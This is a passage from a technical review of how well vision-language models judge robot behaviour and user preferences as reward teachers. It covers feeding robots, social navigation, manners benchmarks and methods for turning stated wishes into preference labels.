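People who need a feeding robot may give fewer of these clues. Ondras and colleagues trained the network on people who could feed themselves, and someone with a high spinal cord injury moves very differently. So they made a version for robot feeding that leaves out the user's posture, gaze and speech but keeps the bite history and the signals from the other two diners. On the recordings of people feeding themselves, this version scored 0.66 and the full network scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation with the diner's behaviour and 1 is perfect. WAFFLE's wearable sensors avoid part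 of this difficulty because they detect chewing and talking directly.

Clues in the scene show what someone wants at the moment better than they show what that person generally likes. For example, chewing shows that a person isn't ready for a bite, but not whether they would rather the arm came in fast once they are ready.

The limit matters less when people would be happy with more than one option. In the derivation, the teacher is right only if it picks the user's favourite. If any acceptable option counts as right, and a(y|q) is the share of users who find option y acceptable, the limit for a generic teacher becomes max a(y|q). These shares can add up to more than 1 because one person can accept several options. A medium speed might be nobody's favourite but acceptable to nine of the ten people at the table, which would raise the limit from 60% to 90%.

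WAFFLE tested a single middle threshold against both standards. On recordings, it matched people's decisions to move or stop only 66.8% of the time. But when 15 other people ate alone with the system at that setting, all 15 called the timing of the bites appropriate. The researchers had expected something like this, because there are often many good moments for a bite. In company, 13 of the 15 found the timing appropriate, and one participant complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". So one setting may be enough when people eat alone, but a personal one matters more when they eat with others.

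The 39% figure for distance needs the same correction. Walters and colleagues asked people how close they could comfortably get, so someone who stopped at 0.3 metres would probably not mind a robot that stayed 1.5 metres away. A robot that only has to drive past can keep a generous distance from everyone by taking a longer route, but one that hands over a cup has to come within reach, and a feeding arm has to come to the mouth. A generic teacher therefore has less room to choose a cautious distance when the task needs contact.

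Still, a user may accept a result they would not have chosen. A robot's help could be slightly irritating at every meal for years, and a test that only records whether each bite was acceptable would not detect this.

### Disagreement between people and noise within a person

So far we have assumed that every user has a settled wish and always reports it correctly. Real answers also contain noise, because people misread a video, press the wrong button, or choose at random when they don't care. This noise limits how accurately any teacher can predict those answers, even one that knows the user perfectly.

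Suppose that 60% of users want the robot slow and 40% want it fast, but each person gives the answer that matches their preference 90% of the time. The share of "slow" answers is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Now suppose that nobody has a settled preference, and every user says "slow" with probability 58% each time. The pooled labels would look the same in both cases, but knowing the user would help predict their answers only in the first.

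| | Settled differences | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "slow" answers | 58% | 58% |
| Best score without knowing the user | 58% | 58% |
| Best score with full knowledge of the user | 90% | 58% |
| Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | 82% | 51% |

Personalisation could add 32 points if the differences between people are settled, but nothing if they are only noise, in which case a robot that tried to adapt to each user would be adapting to random variation. To find out which case applies, researchers can ask the same people again and compare how often a person agrees with themselves with how often two different people agree, as in the last row of the table. Two strangers agree about 51% of the time in both cases, so if people agree with themselves much more often than that, it is evidence of individual preferences.

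This test is possible only if the dataset records who gave each label. Reward models that learn from pooled comparisons discard that information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) offers a partial remedy for what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. The method gives each option a range of scores instead of one, so disagreement remains visible. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the method doesn't track which labels come from the same person. It could represent that half the people want a slow robot and half want a distant one, but not whether they are the same people.

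The best evidence here that individual preferences are more than noise comes from Walters and colleagues' study of how far from a robot people like to stand. Each person walked up to the robot, stepped back to a comfortable distance, and then did both again. In practically all cases, people stepped back to within 0.25 metres of where they had stopped on the way in, which is about as precisely as the researchers could measure from the video. Comfortable distances varied between people from under 0.15 metres to over 1.2 metres. However, the repeats were in a single session and the floor had marks every half metre, so some participants may simply have returned to the same spot.

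*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested whether people can tell when a robot follows their preferences. Thirty able-bodied volunteers had a robot feed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and help them into a jacket. Before each task, they chose how fast the robot should move and how much it should talk. They also chose a setting specific to the task, such as how close the robot should come when feeding them. The robot then did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run used the person's choices and the other used deliberately different ones. In the other task, neither run used the person's choices.

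Participants could answer that the first run used their preferences, that the second did, or that they weren't sure. They were right 72% of the time overall, and 67% of the time for feeding, where the researchers had narrowed the range of speeds for safety. Both figures are well above the 33% expected from random answers. But someone who ticked "slow" without caring about speed could also recognise the slow run, so the result shows mainly that people notice the settings.

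The participants' ratings are more relevant to whether they cared. They rated from 1 to 5 their agreement with the statement that the robot was more pleasant when it used their preferences. The average was 4.02 for tasks in which one run used them and 3.27 for tasks in which neither did. This suggests that the preferences reflected real wishes, though the statement's mention of "the preferences" may have encouraged people to agree.

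Noise also makes the user-blind limit hard to measure. With only a few raters per situation, the largest observed share overestimates the limit on average. If three raters choose between two videos by tossing coins, the true limit is 50%, but they will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 75%. With five raters tossing coins, it is still 69%, not far below the 74.1% calculated from the votes in TASTE. The TASTE raters did share some preferences, since they were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, compared with the 6.25% expected from coin tosses. But the true limit for that dataset is probably lower than 74.1%.

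*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a way to reduce this error by dividing each item's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and scoring predictions against the other. In the coin-tossing example, one group's most common answer would match the other group's answers only half the time, which is the correct ceiling. Under this method, a model score above the ceiling by more than the margin of error counts as a sign of a mistake, such as test answers leaking into the training data, and never as superhuman judgement.

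Splitting the raters corrects the estimate but does not show why they disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, had three annotators per post and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread it. The same doubt applies to rater disagreement in MANNERS-DB, a dataset of judgements about robots' manners. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because people can misjudge themselves in the same way every time, as some drivers do with their driving style.

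Individual preferences can also change. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, had a mobile manufacturing robot approach 72 people in a corridor. As people gained experience with the robot, they were comfortable with it closer to them. Room size and a distracting mental task had no significant direct effect on the distance people wanted, but both made people feel more tense and less in control, and people who felt that way wanted more distance. So when someone gives two different answers a month apart, the reason may be that they have got used to the robot or are having a stressful day, rather than noise or a mistake.

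## Do generic teachers already know good manners?

When almost everyone wants the same thing, the user-blind limit hardly constrains a teacher that has learned what people generally like and dislike. Large models seem to have learned a lot about this, which is the best evidence against the claim that generic teachers capture only task success.

### Finding fault with a finished task

In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a VLM can detect when a robot finishes a task badly. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks. They filmed most of the videos themselves, with a person using a grabber tool to copy robots' movements. In the bad videos, the robot reaches the goal but does something undesirable on the way. For example, it spills orange juice on the table before filling a guest's glass, or knocks a pot of eggs towards the table's edge while moving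 a spatula. The videos form 114 test cases, each with two bad videos that show the same fault, a good video of the task, a list of the faults and a written narration of the bad video.

The main tests used GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM, as it was in January 2024. It received the instruction, up to 30 frames from one video, and a request to list any undesirable or risky behaviour. The prompt contained nothing about a user, so GPT-4V was a generic teacher. It caught 69% of the faults, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid, and it also criticised nearly all the good videos.

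Most of these mistakes were about what had happened rather than what counts as bad. GPT-4V's 262 criticisms of bad videos contained 116 errors in which it described something that was not in the video. Only two criticisms condemned something harmless. In one, GPT-4V objected that the robot let go of a pair of scissors above a table, although the person taking them already had a firm hold.

The researchers then had people check the events in each criticism and tell GPT-4V which ones had not occurred. GPT-4V revised its answers:

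| | GPT-4V alone | After people checked the events |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults that it caught | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62.2% | 98.0% |
| Bad videos in which it reported a fault | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Good videos in which it reported no fault | 6.1% | 98.2% |

Once the imaginary events were gone, people would agree with almost all of GPT-4V's objections. But these checks were perfect, and a robot would have to rely on sensors and other vision models that make mistakes. GPT-4V also caught fewer faults after the checks, because it usually deleted a criticism with a false detail instead of correcting the detail.

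In another experiment, GPT-4 read the narrations instead of watching the videos. It correctly located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. This overstates its ability somewhat, because whoever wrote the narration had already picked out the events that mattered, such as the pot moving closer to the edge of the table.

Guan and colleagues conclude that models are better at judging a plan's style than its correctness. A program can often check whether a plan reaches its goal, and the language models of the time were poor at verifying their own reasoning. Nobody can write a program that checks for every way of doing a chore badly, but a model has learned from its training data much of what people commonly object to. Guan and colleagues therefore suggest using programs to check the goal and models to criticise the style.

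Style here means common human preferences that a robot can violate without failing the task. Most people share these preferences. Hardly anyone, for example, wants juice spilled on the table. Each bad video has a single list of faults, so the benchmark can't show whether GPT-4V could judge behavior that people disagree about.

Their comparison test comes closer to that question and resembles what most vision-language teachers do. When GPT-4V compared a good video with a bad one, it preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. The researchers also paired good videos with their own mirror images, where the right answer is a tie. GPT-4V called a tie only 3.7% of the time and otherwise invented a flaw in one of the videos. When both videos were bad, it always wrongly ranked one above the other. A user's own taste should decide between two good attempts, but GPT-4V's labels there would have been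 arbitrary.

The criticisms were still good enough to improve a real robot arm. A language model wrote the arm's control program, GPT-4V criticised a video of the result, and the language model revised the program. The arm stopped pointing scissors at people after one criticism, and needed about five rounds to stop squashing bread. It never stopped dripping pasta sauce when it lifted a spoon from a jar. GPT-4V's criticism mentioned the drips but not that the arm should wait for them to fall back into the jar, so the revised program only moved the spoon along a different path.

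### What newer models can see

These scores are out of date, and nobody seems to have rerun the benchmark on models from 2025 or 2026. Scores already varied a lot between models in early 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro caught only 18% of the faults. Newer studies test parts of the same ability on other material.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested models on 400 robot actions that people had labelled, and concluded that current frontier models can judge whether an action succeeded, with GPT-6 Astra the most accurate. The view that models judge correctness poorly is therefore out of date, at least for single actions. Identifying the physical cause of a failure was harder. GPT-4V was also weak at this, giving a usable explanation of the cause in only 69% of its valid criticisms.

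Vision-language models still had serious trouble with small visual differences in mid-2026. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two frames from a robot's attempts at a task and asked which showed more progress. Some pairs differed by only a few seconds of motion, or by a slight misalignment that would make the grasp fail. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time across eight simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 93.6% after the researchers trained it on the robot's own successes and failures, so the frames contained evidence that Gemini 3 was failing to use.

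A vision-language teacher needs fine spatial perception to judge style. A fork that stops 3 centimetres from someone's face may look almost the same in a single frame as one that stops at 8 centimetres, and a model that can't tell them apart can't apply what it has learned about comfort.

### Social conduct, in words and on video

The same gap between knowing and seeing appears in social situations. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeats three studies of people's opinions about robots, using language models as the participants. In the first, a robot does something such as dropping a box or driving between two people who are talking. Participants rate from 1 to 5 whether it should then apologise, explain itself, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help or just continue.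 In the second, they rate how desirable, intentional and surprising various acts are.

The researchers compared the ratings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the situations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.82 in the first study and 0.83 in the second, so it could predict well which situations call for an apology and which acts people approve of. Rewording the descriptions in the second study, in case GPT-4 had memorised the published results, barely changed its score.

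A rank correlation can be high even if the model rates everything too favourably, as GPT-4 did. On a five-point scale, it rated two responses, saying what is happening and saying what comes next, 1.8 points higher than people did. A robot that learned from these ratings would probably talk too much for most people, and especially for the user who told the feeding robot to be quiet in company.

The third study tested GPT-4 on acts that people judge differently when a robot does them instead of a human. GPT-4 mostly gave the same score in both cases. The difference between its human and robot scores correlated with the difference in people's scores at 0.64 for how intentional the act seemed, 0.20 for how desirable it was and 0.03 for how surprising it was. A model may therefore be right about how people should behave but wrongly apply the same standard to robots.

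GPT-4 did much worse with video than with text. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave its vision version frames and dialogue from the first study's original videos, it described only half of the videos correctly, and the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Some of its errors fit the claim that generic teachers see only success. When a robot moved inefficiently but reached its goal, GPT-4 reported the success and left out the inefficiency. It also missed that a robot had driven so close to people that they had to step aside, a detail the text description had included.

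A VLM can recommend good actions even when it describes a scene poorly. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a VLM watched people near a robot and recommended what the robot should do. An expert reviewer found its descriptions accurate in only 65 of 108 clips selected by where people were looking, but its recommended actions were good. A robot with few actions to choose from may often do the right thing even when the VLM misreads the scene. This is less likely with style, where the options differ in small ways.

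Training a model for robotics doesn't necessarily help with manners either. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, detected a robot's errors and competence better than the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini but was worse at detailed social judgements. The two models come from different companies, so the specialisation may not explain these differences.

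### Robots that move among people

Robots that drive or walk past people offer a more practical test. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, had GPT-4V advise a small wheeled robot whenever its camera detected a person, a gesture or a door. The robot chose the motion with the lowest total cost,

cost = α × C_goal + β × C_obstacle + γ × C_social

where the three terms penalise moving away from the goal, approaching obstacles and behaving unlike a considerate person, and α, β and γ are weights. GPT-4V supplied the last term by recommending a direction and a change of speed, which the system converted into a forward speed v* and a turning rate ω*. For a motion with forward speed v and turning rate ω, the social cost was

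C_social = a × |v − v*| + b × |ω − ω*|

where a and b are also weights. The further a motion was from the recommendation, the more it cost.

In each of four scenarios, seven people walked towards or across the robot's path and then rated statements such as "The robot obstructed my path" on a five-point scale. After reversing the scores for negative statements, the averages ranged from 4.04 to 4.35 with GPT-4V's advice and from 3.38 to 3.99 with the same planner without the social cost.

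This shows that people like a robot that follows etiquette, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4V already knew the etiquette, because the prompt included rules such as moving to the right when passing a person and not obstructing others' paths. The planner without GPT-4V couldn't recognise a hand signal to stop, and the largest difference in ratings, 0.9 points, was in the scenario with that signal. That planner collided with people or objects more often, which would also lower its ratings. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4V navigated well without explicit rules too, but participants didn't rate that version.

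In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the paths a VLM chose with those people chose. Experts drew three or four possible paths on each image from a robot's camera. Fifty-four participants picked the path closest to how they would walk while respecting social norms, and the researchers queried the VLM 12 times per image. In most images, the VLM's top two choices matched the paths that most people favoured.

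This is a fairly easy test to pass. Two paths picked at random from four would include the most popular one half the time, and two picked from three would include it two-thirds of the time. A robot can follow only one path, and in many scenes people's choices were spread over several, so even the most popular path would not have been what some participants wanted.

Fang, Xiao and colleagues went on to build a navigation system whose VLM they describe as a proxy for the average human, with no attempt to serve those participants. They produced its training data with a prompt for conventions "that most people obey daily". In real-world trials, a four-legged robot using the system kept out of the space between two people talking, didn't cross between a photographer and the person posing, and didn't cut through a queue. The researchers chose situations like these because they follow common patterns,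 which reduced the need to ask people for their opinions afterwards. The trials are good evidence that a VLM can recognise a shared norm in a live scene and that a robot can act on it.

In crowded scenes, 2025 models still had trouble with more basic facts. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people nearly 5,000 questions about 60 short clips from robots in crowds. The questions included where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. The best VLM agreed with people less often than a simple rule-based program did. It also did worse than always giving the most common human answer, which would reach the user-blind limit.

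### The best models of 2026

Two large benchmarks test more recent models on manners in general. For *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,000 images of scenes from a robot's viewpoint, most of them synthetic, and listed actions the robot might take next. At least three annotators marked each action as proper or improper, and the majority vote set the label. GPT-5.5 was the best model overall and came closest to human performance on all seven aspects of conduct, doing particularly well on politeness and privacy. Most models had difficulty with sensitivity to people's feelings.

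GPT-5.5 matched the majority label for 73.7% of the actions in synthetic scenes, and people matched it for 93.2%. Agreement with an annotator picked at random was lower, at 70.7% for GPT-5.5 and 81.0% for people. Even people, who usually give the majority's answer, disagree with an individual annotator about one time in five.

Some of the model's errors also look like minority opinions. In one scene, a couple at a counselling session have fallen silent after a quarrel. The annotators thought the counselling robot should offer them a drink or get ready to hand them tissues, but GPT-5.5 judged that the robot should keep still. The researchers call this a lack of basic social knowledge, though some couples would surely prefer that. Other errors are harder to defend, such as approving of a loud scolding for a child who is reaching for something dangerous.

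Giving GPT-5.5 reference documents about social norms didn't help. Its score, averaged over the two labels with equal weight, went from 72.4 to 72.2. A weaker model, Doubao, rose from 60.3 to 69.2 with the same documents. GPT-5.5 had probably already learned the general rules, so its remaining errors must come from how it applies them to a scene, or from opinions that no general rule settles.

The successor benchmark, *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026), tested 48 models on more than 2,000 video clips. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, averaged 79.5 across several measures, compared with 86.9 for people. The gap is small enough that newer models may soon close it.

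But closing that gap would show only that a model knows what people agree on. Che and colleagues gave candidate annotators a qualifying test and dropped those who agreed with the group less than average, which left eight students. Four of them judged each action, and the researchers excluded actions on which the four didn't largely agree. To limit cultural bias, the researchers used only Chinese annotators and videos of Chinese people. These choices are sensible for measuring knowledge of shared norms, but they remove the cases where a generic teacher is most likely to disappoint someone.

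### Scenes where raters disagree

MANNERS-DB and its successor, MANNERS-DB+, keep those cases. MANNERS-DB has 750 simulated scenes of a robot in a home. About 15 people rated each scene, scoring how appropriate each of eight robot actions would be, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explaining their scores. MANNERS-DB+ covers 3,000 scenes, three types of robot and nine actions, but has only about three raters per scene.

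In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) gave language models a text description of each scene in MANNERS-DB+ and asked them to score the actions. GPT-4o's scores correlated best with the raters' scores, but the correlation was only 0.34, far below the 0.82 and 0.83 that Wachowiak and colleagues found for GPT-4. One likely reason is that those higher figures compare the model with a whole group of participants.

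To see why that matters, suppose a model knew the shared part of people's opinions perfectly. Its correlation with the average of many raters would be close to 1, because their individual differences would cancel out. Its correlation with single raters would be

√(Vs / (Vs + Vd))

where Vs is the variance of the shared part from one scene to another and Vd is the variance due to individual differences and noise. If the two are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If Vd is three times as large, it is 0.5. A model can therefore look excellent against a group and mediocre against its members without having changed at all.

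Doğan and colleagues also sorted the scenes into two groups by how much the raters' scores varied. GPT-4o's typical error was 1.54 points in the scenes where raters disagreed and 1.28 where they agreed. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4o understands disputed scenes less well, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. If the model gives an action the score m, and the raters' scores have an average of μ and a variance of σ², then

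average squared error = (m − μ)² + σ²

Even a model that always gave the average score would have a squared error equal to the variance of the raters' scores, σ². GPT-4o's squared errors are about 2.37 in the disputed scenes and 1.64 in the others. The researchers report the raters' spread as an average logarithm, which corresponds to variances of about 1.28 and 0.55. Subtracting these leaves 1.09 in both groups. GPT-4o was therefore about one point away from the average opinion in both kinds of scene, and the extra error in disputed scenes came from disagreement among the raters.

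This calculation is rough, because averaging logarithms understates the average variance and three raters give a poor estimate of how much people differ. But GPT-4o's correlations with the raters support the same conclusion, since they were almost as high in disputed scenes (0.32) as in the rest (0.35).

A robot could ask its user about only the disputed scenes if it could recognise them. About ten evaluators per dataset looked at 100 scenes and predicted whether others would agree about them, but they did no better than chance, which was 50%. The best classifier was right 64% of the time on MANNERS-DB and 56% on MANNERS-DB+, with chance again at 50%. The lower figure for MANNERS-DB+ is probably due in part to its small number of raters, which would make some scenes look disputed or settled by luck.

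GRACE corrects a language model's scores using the raters' explanations. A second language model converts each explanation into seven categories, such as whether the rater called the action safe or dangerous and whether they thought the people in the scene were busy. A neural network then combines these categories with the first model's scores to predict the rater's score. With GPT-4o's scores as input, the predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the raters' scores and a typical error of 1.09. A similar network without the explanations reached 0.47 and 1.21. That network had no information about the individual rater, so its improvement on GPT-4o's raw scores suggests that those scores also didn't fully match average opinion.

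The further rise to 0.57 may overstate the value of knowing the person, because each explanation came from the rater whose scores the network was predicting. If someone rates vacuuming as very inappropriate and then explains that it is dangerous, the explanation nearly reveals the score. A robot deciding whether to vacuum wouldn't have that explanation unless it asked first. Some explanations also describe the scene more than the person, for example by pointing out that the room is crowded.

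Giving the network a different rater's explanation of the same scene could separate these effects. If it helped just as much, the explanations would be adding information about the scene, and if it helped less, they would be adding information about the person. Another test would be to predict a rater's scores from their answers about other scenes, which is possible with datasets that record who gave each answer, as *InterSocialBench* (2026) does.

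## If the preference is stated in the prompt, does the robot's teacher judge by it?

The easiest user to serve is one who knows what they want and says so. Suppose someone tells the developers of a feeding arm, "Come in slowly, and keep the arm out of my line of sight", and the developers add that sentence to the vision-language teacher's prompt. The user-blind limit no longer applies, because the teacher now has the information it lacked. It also doesn't have to infer the wish from a character sketch, as it would with a persona prompt.

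The model still has to understand the sentence, detect which of two attempts was slower and kept further out of view, and label that attempt as the better one, even if the other got more food into the mouth. The robot then has to learn the difference from the labels. If any step fails, the arm will ignore the user's request, and the outcome alone won't show which step failed.

### Picking a path from a picture

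In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) tested whether VLMs can match a description of a movement to a picture of it. They made 558 problems in simulated homes. In 126, a robot drives across a room, and in 432, an arm moves over a table. For each problem, planning programs generated many paths from the same start to the same goal, and a clustering program kept one from each group of similar paths. The researchers then described each remaining path in words that fitted only that path. Some descriptions were about distance from objects, such as staying away from a window, and others were about the path's style, such as straight, curved, zigzag or shortest.

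Every path reaches the goal, so a model that judged only task success would have to guess. The prompt contained the user's instruction and told the model to rate each path out of 100 for how well it matched. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of showing the paths:

- one picture with all the paths drawn as trails of coloured dots
- a separate picture of each path, which the model scored without seeing the others
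- one picture with all the trails, after the model had first written a structured description of the scene
- a gallery of screenshots, with one row of the robot moving along each path

The single picture worked best. With it, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL chose the right path in 74.4% of the navigation problems about distance and 63.9% of those about style. Separate pictures did worse, probably because the model's scores weren't consistent from one request to the next. Describing the scene first didn't help.

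The gallery was only slightly better than guessing, although it's the closest of the four to what many vision-language teachers receive. Wu and colleagues blame the small screenshots. In a separate test with the dotted trails, accuracy fell roughly in line with image size. A robot already records where its arm has been, so drawing the route onto a camera image would be an easy improvement for many teachers.

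The evidence that VLMs judge distance better than style is weak. Only 36 navigation problems were about style, so 63.9% is 23 right answers, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. On the arm problems, the best score for style (69.5%, by GPT-4o) was slightly higher than the best score for distance (66.3%, by Qwen2.5-VL).

The models often failed to find the shortest or longest path, and they sometimes picked a colour that wasn't in the picture. A model can surely interpret the word "shortest", so the path errors come from measuring the picture. A planning program can compute the length of a path exactly, so there is little reason to leave that job to a VLM.

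Training on 98 examples helped a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL, which then got 75% of a test set right, though the set had only 28 problems. The models in this study are also well behind the best models of late 2026. But Sudhakar and colleagues found in mid-2026 that Gemini 3 still had trouble with small visual differences, so newer models may still have this problem.

### How good do the labels have to be?

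A teacher that is right three times out of four may be good enough, depending on how it goes wrong. Suppose the user wants the slower attempt, and the teacher picks it with probability c. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the slower attempt a reward that is higher by

ln(c / (1 − c))

which is 1.10 if c is 0.75 and 0.58 if c is 0.64. Random mistakes shrink the difference without reversing it, so the robot can still learn to be slow. The main risk is that some other part of the reward outweighs such a small difference.

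If the teacher can't detect speed, c is 0.5 and the difference is zero. The robot then moves at whatever speed the rest of its training favours. If the reward for success is discounted over time, it hurries. So when the teacher can't detect a preference the user stated, the robot may do the opposite.

Mistakes that depend on the scene do more damage. If a model tends to mistake the most conspicuous trail for the longest, it will make the same error in every similar layout. More labels would then only make the reward model more confident in that error.

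### What pictures leave out

A still image shows where things are at one moment, such as a gripper holding a mug by the handle or an arm close to a face. It doesn't show speed or smoothness, which depend on how position changes over time. Force is even harder to see. A gripper can squeeze a china mug gently or hard without any visible difference, although a soft object like a slice of bread would visibly deform.

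Li and colleagues accounted for these limits when they built LIBERO-PeRM. They use a VLM to check from images whether the robot respected certain preferences, such as which part of an object it gripped. They instruct the VLM not to infer speed, acceleration, smoothness or clearance height, and to answer "unverifiable" if the images are inconclusive. Programs measure those four properties from the robot's recorded movements. Five of the benchmark's eight motion preferences depend on one of them: speed up, slow down, avoid sudden acceleration, move higher, and stay close to the ground.

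*RePace* (2026), a method for making robots repeat demonstrations faster, divides the work in a similar way. A VLM describes the objects, obstacles and free space, while the speed and path length come from the robot's records.

| What the user cares about | One still image | Path drawn on an image | Video | Robot's movement records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an object | At that moment only | Roughly, from one viewpoint | Roughly, from one viewpoint | Yes, if they include the object's position |
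| Shape of the path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed and pauses | No | No, unless the dots mark equal times | Yes, if the model knows the time between frames | Yes |
| Smoothness | No | Bends, but not jerks in speed | If the frames are close together | Yes |
| Force | Only if something visibly gives way | No | Only if something visibly gives way | Only with a suitable sensor |
| Where the robot grips an object | Yes | No | Yes | Only if someone records it |

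Researchers often discard some of what a video could show. Liang and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F as a baseline on only the last frame of each attempt, so its labels couldn't depend on how the robot got there. Even a fairly dense sample of frames can miss a brief event. If a teacher receives 32 evenly spaced frames of a 16-second attempt, the frames are about half a second apart. A jolt that lasts a fifth of a second would have about a 40% chance of appearing in one, and that frame might look normal.

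Current models also make poor use of the motion they do receive. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tested video models on six new sets of questions about motion, including some about relative speed. Open models averaged between 43.5% and 55.5%, and models specially trained to read motion averaged 94.5% to 96.3%. When the researchers replaced each video with its middle frame repeated, the specially trained models fell to about 38%. The open models' scores on the full videos were therefore not far above what a specially trained model scores without any motion.

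In a harder test, the movement sped up or slowed down halfway through the video. The open models scored between 19.4% and 51.9%, and the trained ones between 92.5% and 99.2%. So a VLM can learn to detect changes in speed, and a teacher built on such a model might handle a request like "slow down near my face". The new speed differences in these tests were large, though, with one motion at least 1.6 times as fast as the other, and a smaller difference could easily bother a user.

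Some teachers receive style criteria in their prompts. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which ranks robot policies, has a VLM describe each video's smoothness, continuity, progress and visible contact and effort. The VLM then compares the descriptions and has to name a winner. A developer could replace these general criteria with one user's wishes. But as with RL-VLM-F, differences that the descriptions leave out can't affect the choice.

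In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot's reward to cover smooth movement and safe contact as well as progress. Their prompt has space for a written scoring guide and a list of failures that reduce a frame's score to zero, so a user's wishes could go there. But GPT-5.5 receives the frames of an attempt in shuffled order and is told to ignore the order and score each frame by itself, which makes it impossible to judge smoothness.

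The information about smoothness comes from a person instead. An expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, taking into account cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact. GPT-5.5 produced 12 candidate sets of scores for each attempt. Chen and colleagues kept one set per attempt, choosing the sets so that their totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible, and then trained a reward model on these scores.

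This selection gives the method a lot of freedom. The 100 pairs contain about 200 attempts, so most attempts appear in only one pair. The method can often match the expert by keeping a generous set of scores for the attempt the expert preferred and a harsh set for the other. The totals would then agree with the expert even if GPT-5.5's scores didn't reflect smoothness at all. The robot did get much better at its tasks. For example, its success rate at passing a plate from one hand to the other rose from 53% to 96%, but that doesn't show whether it also moved more smoothly.

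*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a VLM to score a named quality directly. The researchers insert the quality's name into the question "What is the score for …?" and supply images from two cameras over the whole attempt. One reward model can then score each quality separately. The model learns what each name means from preferences that people must still provide.

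### Reading numbers instead of pictures

If images hide speed and smoothness, a language model could read the robot's records instead. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated arm opening a door. GPT-4o judged pairs of attempts either from selected frames or from a text version of the records, which list details such as the positions of the gripper and the door at each step.

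In one pair, both attempts opened the door, but in one of them the arm hesitated and drifted back a little. GPT-4o detected this from the numbers but not from the frames. In another pair, the gripper touched the hinge side of the door instead of the handle, which GPT-4o detected only from the frames. From the numbers alone, it also once concluded that both attempts had opened the door when only one had.

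These are hand-picked examples, but a larger check pointed the same way. The researchers collected human labels for 200 pairs of attempts at pressing a button. Labels from frames were generally more accurate when the two attempts looked more different. Labels from records were generally more accurate when the attempts differed more in what the paper calls volatility, which is the average size of

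x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)

where x(t) is the list of recorded states and actions at step t. For something that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, this is always zero. For something that moves in jerks through 0, 2, 2 and 4, its average size is 2.

PRIMT uses labels from both frames and records. If the two conflict, it gives more weight to the frame-based label when the attempts look very different, and more to the record-based label when the attempts differ a lot in volatility. This would suit a user with mixed wishes, such as "grip it by the handle, and don't jerk". However, PRIMT's prompts are about which attempt better achieves the task, so it hasn't been tested on what a particular user wants.

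### Turning a wish into a scoring program

PrefCLM, an earlier system from the same group, does use the person's own words. Its language models never label a pair of attempts directly. They write programs that do it, in the following steps:

1. Ten copies of GPT-4o each receive a description of the task, an outline of what the robot records, and the user's wish.
2. Each copy writes a program that takes the states and actions of a whole attempt and returns a score. The programs differ in their criteria and in how much weight they give to each.
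3. An expert can compare a few pairs of attempts (15 in the simulated experiments), and the system then drops programs that disagree with the expert too often.
4. The remaining programs score every pair that needs a label, and the system combines their scores into one label.
5. The user watches the robot and comments. The language models revise their programs, and the system relabels the attempts it has stored.

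Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who says the spoon's path to the mouth is too direct and should curve more naturally. One language model might give more weight to smoothness, while another might add a criterion for how much the path curves. Because the system also relabels old attempts, a comment late in training can still change what the robot learns from them.

PrefCLM combines the scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave part of a program's belief unassigned to either attempt. If one program gives a slow attempt 6 points and a fast one 4, their shares are 60% and 40%. The unassigned part is 0.3 times one minus the gap between the shares, or 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24. The remaining 0.76 is split 60 to 40, so the program's belief is 0.456 for slow and 0.304 for fast. If a second program gives 8 points and 2, its belief is 0.704 for slow and 0.176 for fast, with 0.12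 unassigned.

The system multiplies the two sets of beliefs together, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is 0.77 for slow, 0.19 for fast and 0.04 for undecided, so the label is "slow".

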